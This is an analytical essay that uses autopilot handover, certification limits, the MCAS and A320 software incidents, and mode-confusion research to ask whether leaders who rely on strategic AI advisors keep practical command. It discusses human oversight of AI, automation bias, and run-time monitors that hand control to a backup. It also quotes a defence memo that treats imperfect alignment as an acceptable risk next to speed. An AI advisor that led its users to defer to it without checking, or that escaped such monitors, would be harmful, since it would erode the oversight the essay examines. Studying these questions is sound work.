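# Aircraft Autopilot and Handback as an Analogy for Delegating Strategy to AI Advisors

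## Autopilots, AI advisors and the argument that links them

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold or follow targets the pilots have set, such as a heading, an altitude or a programmed route. Airline crews leave it engaged for most of a typical flight, and hardly anyone thinks they give up command by doing so. The captain stays legally responsible for the aircraft and keeps the final say over where it goes.

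People who write about AI have borrowed this arrangement as a model. Governments and armed forces now use strategic AI advisors, which are AI systems that provide analysis, forecasts or recommendations for high-stakes choices by states or large organisations, while people formally decide. If a pilot can hand over hours of flying and remain in command, perhaps a minister or a general can hand over much of the analysis behind a decision and remain in command too. Whether that follows depends a good deal on how aviation arranges the handover.

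### Who does what on the flight deck

An airliner normally has two pilots. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or by instructing the automation. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the instruments, usually works the radio, and speaks up when something looks wrong. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, but the captain is in command in either role. So captains command aircraft every day while a colleague does the flying, with or without automation.

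The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats monitoring as skilled work. Its *AC 120-71B* (2017) gives airlines guidance on defining monitoring duties and training pilots to perform them. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) groups monitoring with flying by hand, managing automated systems and managing energy (roughly, the aircraft's combined speed and height).

An autopilot can be fairly simple. In most light aircraft, according to the FAA training handbook chapter *Automated Flight Control*, it controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (banking left or right). It can hold a heading and altitude, or follow a programmed course using directions from a navigation system. Autothrust, which Boeing calls autothrottle, adjusts engine power to hold a speed or a thrust setting. The crew enters the route and the aircraft's weight into a computer called the flight management system. It then calculates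 a path and speeds for the other equipment to follow. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted it among the core systems of cockpit automation.

A flight director is a display that shows pilots what control inputs to make but does not make them. SKYbrary's *Autopilot Flight Director System (AFDS)* (2025) describes pitch and roll guidance that is overlaid on the main flight display and that the autopilot follows when engaged. When the autopilot is off, the pilot follows the guidance by hand, moving the controls until a small aircraft symbol lines up with the command bars. The pilots' association AOPA says the pilot then acts "very much like an autopilot servo", the motor that moves the controls. Seeing a pilot's hands on the controls is therefore weak evidence that the pilot is choosing the manoeuvre.

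Suppose a controller clears the flight to climb to 35,000 feet. The pilot flying dials in the new altitude and the pilot monitoring checks the number. The flight director indicates nose up, the autopilot raises the nose, and autothrust adds power. A strip of text on the main display changes to show the new mode. A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system behaves, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Near 35,000 feet, the automation levels the aircraft off. It has flown the whole climb, but people chose the altitude based on traffic, weather and fuel.

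### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to describe which part of a task a machine has taken over. It divides tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The model has a ten-step scale for the choice of action. Near the bottom, the computer offers a complete set of options. At the next two levels, it narrows them to a few and then suggests one. Halfway up, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the top, it acts and ignores the person.

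An autopilot belongs mainly to the last stage, carrying out actions. The fit is imperfect because a flight management system does some analysis and choosing when it works out an efficient descent, but it does this to reach a destination within constraints that people entered. The flight director belongs one stage earlier, since it selects the control input and the pilot carries it out.

A strategic AI advisor works at the second and third stages, analysing and helping to choose. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes military decision-support systems in similar terms. They parse raw intelligence, combine scattered data into a coherent picture, and then generate, evaluate and rank possible courses of action for the person who decides. An autopilot therefore starts work after the pilots have decided what they want, whereas an advisor starts before its users have decided,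 and they base their decision partly on its output.

The model is better for classifying machines than for predicting how people will cope with them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with a fellow researcher that models of this kind may not describe how those operators behave. An advisor's place at the third stage doesn't by itself determine how much its users will defer to it.

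### How governments and armed forces use AI advisors

The most literal case is the United Arab Emirates. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. In September 2026 the Cabinet approved a larger system of 32 specialised AI advisors. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisors analyse policies and legislation, assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the Cabinet, and present recommendations drawn from an approved set of sources. At the same meeting ministers approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions with the AI advisor's support, which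 moves the AI's role slightly beyond advice and towards carrying out decisions.

American intelligence agencies are moving the same way. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as having no human involvement. Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would help to draft key judgments but would not do the analysts' thinking, according to remarks quoted in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, and a busy reader may take in little else, so drafting them seems hard to separate from the thinking.

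The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department said that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Much of this work concerns targeting, which is below the level of grand strategy, but the department's plans for the project also include campaign planning.

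Leaders relied on other people's analysis long before AI. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) points out that military staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information that bears on a decision. Each section handles part of it and passes its judgments up. AI mostly adds speed. In a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and they scored 97 percent for viability. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. The comparison was somewhat tilted in the AI's favor, because the vendor had cleaned and arranged the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Even after heavily discounting these results, a rival would find the gap hard to ignore.

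If an adversary can go from warning to options in seconds, a careful day of staff work may address a situation that has already passed. Both sides then have a reason to cut slow steps, including checking a machine's analysis. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made a version of this reasoning official in a strategy memorandum of 9 January, published by the Department of War (2026). He wrote that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. The memorandum calls for the newest models to be in service within 30 days of public release and lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials should remove blockers.

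Regulators certify an autopilot before airlines may use it, and no airline can gain an edge by skipping certification. Military users, by contrast, are adopting decision support faster than researchers are studying its effects on them. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), there is still little behavioural research in military settings on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag.

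### The argument and the main objection

Set out in premises, the case for reassurance is short:

1. Pilots who delegate flying to an autopilot remain in command of the flight.
2. Leaders who rely on a strategic AI advisor are in a relevantly similar position.
3. So leaders who rely on a strategic AI advisor remain in command of their decisions.

The weight falls on "relevantly similar". A critic can grant that pilots remain in command and then ask what makes it true. The main objection is that autopilot use is defensible only under four conditions, and that an AI advisor may meet few of them:

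- Tested limits. Makers and regulators have established an operating envelope, the stated and tested conditions in which people may rely on the system. For an autopilot this includes the flight envelope, the range of speed, altitude, attitude and load in which the aircraft can fly safely.
- Visible state. Displays tell the pilots which modes are active or armed, so they can check what the automation is doing.
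- Workable handback. The task can return from the automation to a person, whether by plan or suddenly, in a form the person can take on.
- Retained skill. Pilots keep up, by practice, the ability to fly without the automation.

If these conditions explain why pilots stay in command, and an AI advisor lacks them, then the comparison with autopilot doesn't support the claim that leaders stay in command too. Leaders might still be in command for some other reason, but that would need a separate argument.

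Both the argument and the objection are pieced together from writers' remarks about AI at work, in war and in general. Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, comes closest to the reassuring side. Spinellis treats delegation to AI agents as ordinary management, in which managers hand over execution but remain accountable. Spinellis writes that we would be appalled at a pilot who left the landing to an untrained flight attendant, yet pilots routinely delegate "well-defined flight phases" to the autopilot. The comparison depends heavily on those phases being well defined. Spinellis would give AI agents tasks that are bounded, observable, reversible and open to objective checks, and warns that professionals who delegate all analysis may lose the ability to judge it. Because a strategic advisor supplies analysis, the essay supports the autopilot analogy for routine tasks but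 somewhat weakens it for strategy.

Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz, writing in Communications of the ACM, prefer to model AI on the co-pilot, who works under the pilot's direction while the pilot makes the critical decisions. Advait Sarkar's 2024 reply, "When copilot becomes autopilot", argues that people are sliding into ceding control to AI, and its title uses "autopilot" for that danger. Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026) traces this exchange and adds the journalist John Naughton's complaint that the co-pilot metaphor leaves the human "nominally in charge" while making dependency and lost skill seem natural.

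A few writers accept both the comparison and its conditions. Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* recommends that firms using AI publish operating procedures, name a "captain" accountable for the finished work, and stage failures every quarter so that staff practise recovering from them. The CEO Magazine's *Are You Flying, Or Are You Being Flown?* warns organisations about losing control of their own decisions, citing the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, do not discuss aircraft but dispute the conclusion, arguing that the US military's rapid adoption of AI is already reconfiguring decision-making authority.

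Part of this disagreement comes from the word "command". Leaders keep command in the legal sense by definition, because a strategic AI advisor is a system whose users formally decide. Even a president who signed every recommendation unread would have command in this sense. The more useful dispute is over practical command, which requires that leaders can tell when the advice is going wrong and are able to decide otherwise. The Department of War's assurance about Agent Network could be legally true even if leaders lacked practical command.

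Defenders of the comparison can answer the objection by saying that engineers could build the missing conditions. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, takes a step toward this. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, and each recommendation comes with a justification that the decision-maker can trace to the underlying data. The justification helps make the system's state visible, but it doesn't help an officer who no longer has the skill to assess it.

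Their other reply is that aviation sets too strict a standard for advice. A faulty autopilot command moves the aircraft at once, but people can question a faulty recommendation or ask someone else before acting on it. How much protection this gives depends on how much time the decision allows. A cabinet weighing legislation may have weeks to get a second opinion, while a commander who receives options within seconds and believes the enemy has the same technology may have almost no time.

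## The operating envelope: limits within which automation may act

Tested limits come first among the four conditions because the others depend on them. Pilots can't tell that automation has exceeded its limits unless someone has established what those limits are. An operating envelope covers speed and altitude, the environment in which equipment works properly, and how much a system may do without a person's agreement. An aircraft can be well within one of these limits and outside another.

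### Limits on state, conditions and authority

State limits make up the flight envelope. Every airliner has a maximum operating speed, for example. Certification criteria require a red warning message and a repeating chime when the aircraft exceeds it, according to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447. Manufacturers often set a limit short of the point of danger. At the A330's recommended maximum altitude, a gust or a turn can raise the load on the wings to 1.3 times normal before disturbed airflow starts to shake the aircraft.

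Condition limits apply to the aircraft's surroundings. The FAA's guidance for airliner makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), calls for them to show that equipment works throughout the normal operating envelope in the flight manual, and in turbulence, lightning and precipitation. They need to show this only up to the severity set by certification standards and precedent, and real weather can be worse. For example, the A330's airspeed probes have electric heaters to keep ice out, but BEA found that a dense enough cloud of ice crystals can exceed the conditions for which the probes qualified. The crystals bounce off the aircraft's skin and leave no visible ice, so a crew can fly out of the probes' envelope without seeing anything unusual on the aircraft.

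Authority limits define what a system may do by itself and who can overrule it. The A330 procedures that Air France pilots used stated that "an automatic system is, and must remain, an aid". Crews were to disconnect any automatic system that behaved unexpectedly, unless they could immediately explain why, and to correct a deviation before analysing it if necessary. Pilots therefore didn't have to show that the autopilot was wrong before switching it off.

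### How the A330 gives up its protections

On the A330, these limits interact. The flight computers enforce state limits only while their data look sound. When the data conflict, the computers lose some of their authority to override the pilot.

The aircraft is fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move each control surface. The rule for turning stick input into movement is called a control law. There are three main control laws, one of which has two versions.

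| Control law | Stick forward or back commands | Stick sideways commands | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Pitch and bank angle, load factor, high speed, high angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Fewer: load factor still limited, no high angle-of-attack protection |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Roll control surfaces directly | Fewer: load factor still limited, no high angle-of-attack protection |
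| Direct | Pitch control surfaces directly | Roll control surfaces directly | None |

Load factor, which passengers feel as g, is the load on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Above a critical angle, the wing stalls, meaning the airflow breaks away from it and it loses much of its lift.

In normal law the A330 can't stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The computers keep the angle of attack below the critical value, and if the engines don't provide enough thrust for level flight, the aircraft descends. In alternate and direct law the pilot can stall it, and the remaining protection is a warning, which consists of a voice calling "stall, stall", a cricket sound and a light. At a normal cruising speed of Mach 0.8 (80 percent of the speed of sound), the warning begins only about 1.5 degrees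 above the current angle of attack. BEA equates one degree in cruise with about 25 knots of speed, so the margin is roughly 40 knots. The warning stops working if all three airspeed readings fall below 60 knots, because the computers then treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid.

The aircraft removes a protection when something has gone wrong because the protection overrides the pilot, and a computer with false data may override a pilot who is right. This happened in 2008 on Qantas flight 72, another A330. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, describes how one of the aircraft's three air-data units produced false spikes in angle of attack. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got past the computers' checks. The computers pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall, injuring more than 100 passengers. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

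Withdrawing the protection lowers the risk of another Qantas 72, but it leaves the crew without a familiar safeguard at a moment when their own airspeed displays may also be wrong.

### Voting on airspeed

The A330 has three airspeed systems, each with its own Pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice in the tube lowers the measured pressure and therefore the calculated speed. In BEA's worked example, an A330 is cruising at 35,000 feet when ice lowers its airspeed reading from a correct 272 knots to 97 knots, although the aircraft hasn't slowed.

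Suppose one probe ices up like this while the other two stay clear, so that the three readings are 272, 270 and 97 knots.

1. The computers normally use the median, the middle value, which here is 270 knots. A plain average would give 213, so a single bad probe would have put the result almost 60 knots out.
2. Because 97 is too far from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining pair. The working airspeed is now 271 knots.
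3. Suppose the probe that reads 270 then ices up as well, and its reading drops to 180. The two remaining values are 92 knots apart. If that gap exceeds the permitted difference, the computers reject both values and change to alternate 2 law.

At the last step, the two remaining readings disagree and neither has a majority. One is still correct, but the computers cannot identify it, so they stop using either.

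Voting works only if the sensors don't fail at the same time. If two probes ice up together and the readings are 272, 99 and 97 knots, the median is 99, so the computers would reject the correct reading as the outlier and use an airspeed of 98 knots. A separate check catches some of these failures. If the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers change to alternate 2 law even if the sensors agree. An aircraft would have to decelerate at about 1.6 g to slow down that quickly, so such a drop is almost certainly a measurement error.

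This check can miss failures too. A fall of 171 knots, from 270 to 99, would stay below 30 knots per second if spread evenly over more than about six seconds, so two probes that iced up together at that pace could pass both tests.

The autopilot runs on different computers, which do their own comparison and disconnect it if they have fewer than two valid air-data sources. Ice usually blocks a probe for only a minute or two, and the readings may soon agree again, but the autopilot stays off until a pilot re-engages it.

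### What one in a billion means

Under the FAA's scheme, the worse the effect of a system failure, the rarer it has to be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
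| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to be reliable, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Even if a maker shows that a part is extremely reliable, something else in the design must prevent a catastrophe if the part fails.

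The billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in 10 million for all system causes together. Analysing every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them:

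1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

These are round guesses. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable service record, and it says the figure isn't a goal for accident rates.

Testers cannot confirm a failure rate this low by counting failures in flight. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300,000 years to reach a billion hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without seeing it.

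Makers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts, which they get from tests and service records. They work backwards from the event they fear to the combinations of faults that could cause it, using a diagram called a fault tree. Suppose two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing the aircraft in any given hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, which comfortably meets the target.

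The weak point is the assumption that the two parts fail independently. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both parts, such as a fire or a shared design error, those failures alone happen once in 100 million hours, ten times the allowed rate. The FAA therefore recommends separate studies of shared causes. It also says that a calculation alone is generally not enough for a catastrophic failure, and that meeting the numerical limit is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

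Software is harder to fit into this scheme because a programming error doesn't develop at a measurable rate, as wear in a valve does. It is present from the start and takes effect whenever certain inputs occur. Complex systems also have too many possible states to test them all. The FAA instead accepts development assurance, a process in which engineers write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the possible effect of an error, the more rigorous the process has to be. This process is good evidence of careful work, but it doesn't measure how often the software will fail.

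In its safety case, a manufacturer may also count on the pilots to deal with a failure, provided that this doesn't take exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks. The FAA expects such assumptions to agree with service experience and studies of human performance, and the manufacturer has to consider how long pilots take to respond.

The one-in-a-billion target applies only to failures that would probably destroy the aircraft, which lends some support to the view that aviation sets too strict a standard for advice. An AI advisor whose mistakes people reliably catch might belong in a much milder class, but that classification depends on people actually catching them.

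### Run-time assurance

Development assurance suits software whose intended behaviour engineers can specify in advance. It suits a controller that learned its behaviour from data much less well, because nobody can write out its requirements in the same detail. Run-time assurance lets engineers use such a controller by adding a simple monitor, which passes control to a simple backup when the aircraft gets close to a limit. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup.

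The monitor has to switch to the backup before the aircraft reaches the limit. For example, a drone that must stay above 500 feet might be descending at 20 feet per second under a complex controller. The backup takes one second to respond and then slows the descent by 5 feet per second every second. The drone drops 20 feet during the delay and another 40 feet while levelling off (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so the monitor has to act at 560 feet or higher. If the drone is descending twice as fast, it drops 200 feet in total, and the monitor has to act at 700 feet or higher.

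US Air Force F-16s carry a system of roughly this kind, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The A330's stall protection is similar in that it lets the pilot do anything except exceed a limit.

The method works only if someone can express the limit as a quantity that sensors can measure, and if the sensors are right. The backup also needs a safe state it can reach, one that keeps harm low while people work out what is wrong. For an aircraft, steady level flight well above the ground will usually do. It is much less obvious what a monitor would measure to catch a bad recommendation about sanctions, or what the equivalent of level flight would be.

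### MCAS: one sensor and a three-second assumption

Boeing's MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) shows what can happen when a similar safeguard relies on bad inputs. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high angles of attack. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, so it wasn't an autopilot. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

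The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, that sensor was reading far too high on Lion Air flight 610. The pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down movement with switches on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later because the sensor was still reading high. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing had disabled that cutout while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to push the nose down even when a pilot was pulling back. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

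MCAS was designed to switch on only under defined conditions, and a formula limited the size of each command. But a single sensor determined whether those conditions held, and if that sensor gave a false reading, the commands could repeat for as long as the false reading lasted. The limit on each command therefore did little to restrict their total effect.

The certification scheme partly explains how this was approved. Boeing had classed the hazard as major, and the rule that no single failure may be the cause applies only to catastrophic hazards, so a design that relied on one sensor could pass. The classification depended on how pilots would respond. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing also hadn't examined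 what repeated false activations would do. Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew were wrong and were inconsistent with classing the hazard as major.

The same investigators, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, said these assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines. This makes the case more worrying for certification in general, because Boeing could follow the accepted guidance about pilots and still be wrong about them.

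Boeing's choices were one of several causes. The investigators also found that someone had miscalibrated the sensor during maintenance, and that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights. The previous flight's crew had met the same fault and landed safely. Under the FAA's current standard, makers should allow for reasonably foreseeable mistakes by both mechanics and pilots, so it is a weak defence to argue that the limits were good enough for a well-maintained aircraft and a crew that recognised the problem.

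According to a Boeing statement in World of Aviation, the redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ, the comparison can't show which is right, so the sensible response is for the system to do nothing. The same problem arises in the A330's computers when only two airspeed readings are left.

Anyone who rates an AI advisor as low-risk because people can question it is making the same kind of assumption about its users. The assumption may well be true of a particular cabinet or headquarters, but it needs evidence from people doing the job under the time pressure they will face.

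### The A320 action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US accident investigation records. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected the path.

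The autopilot stayed engaged throughout. The suspected component was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of the units that move the surfaces for pitch and roll. Switching off the autopilot would not by itself have disabled this computer, because the A320 also needs it when a pilot flies by hand. So a limit on the autopilot's authority may not limit the computers below it.

Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. SIDC reports that Airbus tested various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out every other explanation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, attributed the vulnerability to a software update, version L104. Airbus had introduced L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight,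 according to an Airbus document that AeroMorning describes.

SIDC doubts that the Sun was responsible, because no solar particle storm was under way that day, and thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. This matters for the operating envelope because airlines could in principle ground aircraft during solar storms, but cosmic rays reach cruising altitude all the time. If SIDC is right, aircraft with L104 were exposed to the hazard in ordinary flight conditions.

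*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defence, which is the same voting principle used for airspeed. Three channels do the same calculation, and if a particle corrupts one, the other two outvote it. Software can add another layer of protection. On the Airbus A380's landing gear system, which Daniels worked on, the programmers kept three copies of all critical data so that the system could detect and repair a damaged one. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels didn't cross-check, though he calls this a guess. Regulators had published guidance on particle strikes years earlier, but the weakness still passed certification.

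EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives on 28 November, 29 days after the incident. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, though an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. SIDC puts the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000 and says that fewer than 100 were still grounded by 1 December. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covered might need the fix, at three hours' labour each.

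Regulators grounded half the world's A320-family fleet on suspicion, although the investigation had reached no firm conclusions, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. EASA and the FAA feared that, in the worst case, the elevators could move violently enough to exceed the strength of the airframe. By contrast, the 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after the Lion Air 610 crash. Regulators grounded it worldwide only in March 2019, after a second crash, in Ethiopia, brought the death toll to 346.

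The remedy was mostly to go back to the previous software, L103+. That worked because Airbus could identify exactly which aircraft had L104, and because it already had an older version with a record in service. Users of AI advisors could keep old versions too, but the Department of War's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release leaves little time to build such a record.

In July 2026 EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which also lets airlines install later computers that Airbus has approved, as long as they don't use L104. The directive still lists the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

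## Mode annunciation and mode confusion

Tested limits protect pilots only if they know what the automation is doing. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and a setting that is harmless in one can be fatal in another. In 1992 the crew of an A320 flew a working aircraft into a mountain, probably because they were wrong about which mode was active. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of text on each pilot's main display, guards against this mistake by showing which modes are in use.

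### Active and armed modes

The strip has separate fields for thrust, the vertical path and the lateral path. An active mode is controlling the aircraft now, while an armed mode will become active automatically when some condition is met. In a climb, for example, the active vertical mode might hold a rate of climb while an armed altitude mode is set to level the aircraft off at the altitude the pilots selected. If the altitude mode isn't armed, some autopilots will climb through that altitude.

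European regulators required the A320 to display the active mode and every mode the pilot had armed. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a button's position did not meet this requirement, because it shows only what the pilot last selected and the mode may have changed since. The mode changes when the aircraft levels off, for example. It can also change to protect the aircraft. If a pilot selects too high a rate of climb on a Boeing 737-300, the autopilot drops that rate and switches to a mode that keeps a safe speed. Selecting a mode for one system can also change the mode of another. Flight directors change modes without a command too, as Air France 447's did.

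Modes also differ in which instructions they follow. In a 2007 report to NASA, which the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes, a Boeing 757 captain described a descent in which the first officer set 6,100 feet and selected flight level change, a mode that did not enforce the altitude limits along the approach. While the captain was checking the programmed route, the aircraft sank to about 9,400 feet just before a point it had to cross at 10,000 feet or higher. According to Aviation Week's *Incidents Reveal Mode Confusion*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed 184 incidents involving mode awareness and found that 74 percent concerned vertical navigation, as this one did.

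### Mode confusion as a mismatch between two state machines

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), the computer scientist John Rushby describes both the automation and the pilot's understanding of it as state machines. A state machine has a set of states and rules for how each event moves it from one to another.

Suppose the automation is in state *s* and the pilot's mental model is in state *m*. An event *e*, such as a button press, moves the automation to *f*(*s*, *e*) and the mental model to *g*(*m*, *e*). The mental model is usually simpler than the automation, so the analyst has to specify which of its states match which states of the automation. Mode confusion begins when *s* and *m* match but *f*(*s*, *e*) and *g*(*m*, *e*) do not.

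On this definition, mode confusion can occur without a slip by the pilot or a malfunction. Automation that works as designed can still behave differently from what a pilot applying a sensible rule expects.

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the altitude capture. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered its capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and at the same moment disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to select a climb of about 4,000 feet per minute. This cancelled the capture mode, and nothing remained to stop the climb. At 5,000 feet he said, "Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

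The altitude capture had in fact armed. In a plausible mental model, the pilot tracks only whether the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude. Once the capture is armed, the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, and continues to expect this until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot disarms the capture.

| Event | Active vertical mode | Capture armed | Aircraft will level off | Pilot expects it to level off |
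|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of climb | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a new rate of climb | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

If the captain had turned the wheel while the capture was still armed, the aircraft would have climbed faster and then levelled off. He turned it a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon for any display to have prevented the mistake. A better display might have helped him notice it afterwards, since he had about 15 seconds before reaching 5,000 feet. The display indicated that the capture was no longer armed only by a blank space where "ALT" had been.

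### Searching for mismatches before flight

Because the definition is exact, software can search for confusions by model checking, which means trying every possible sequence of events and reporting any that ends in a mismatch. Rushby's program found the altitude problem in 0.24 seconds.

Researchers already knew about that problem, so the program's checks of the proposed repairs were more informative. Two earlier analysts, Leveson and Palmer, had suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. The program found that a pilot who selected altitude hold on the way up would then cancel the capture, perhaps without expecting to. Rushby changed this, and the program found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel the capture, the aircraft could keep levelling off. After one more change, the program found no mismatches.

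Rushby then modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the capture is armed, and added a light that shows whether it is. As long as this pilot checked the light before each action, the result was never a surprise. Other designs may not give the pilot enough information to avoid surprises. Rushby notes that Degani and Heymann had described an autopilot in service whose displays made it impossible to predict the effects of some actions accurately.

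These results hold only for Rushby's models. He did not know whether his specification matched the real autopilot, and the mental model was an informed guess. His method also leaves out attention, so it can show where a reasonable pilot might go wrong but not how often pilots do. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined model checking with simulation to find such problems early in design.

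### What twenty pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods tested what pilots believed by asking 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had experience on the type and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced faults and asked questions.

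Most of the pilots handled routine tasks well, such as changing the route or setting up a landing. They did much worse on questions about unusual situations and about what the automation would do next.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main autothrottle indications during take-off | 15 of 20 missed at least one |
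| Say at what altitude the go-around mode becomes available during landing | 15 of 20 did not know |
| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's guidance signals | 14 of 20 knew no method, or suggested at least one that would fail |
| Explain how the automation holds speed in one kind of programmed descent | 11 of 20 could not |
| Predict what happens if the selected rate of climb is too high | 11 of 20 could not |

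The take-off question is the most worrying, because a pilot abandoning a take-off has no time to look anything up. Below 64 knots, the 737's autothrottle drives the engines towards take-off power. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back and lets go, the autothrottle pushes them forward again. Two pilots said they would hold the levers back just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who didn't expect the levers to move would think to hold them in a real emergency.

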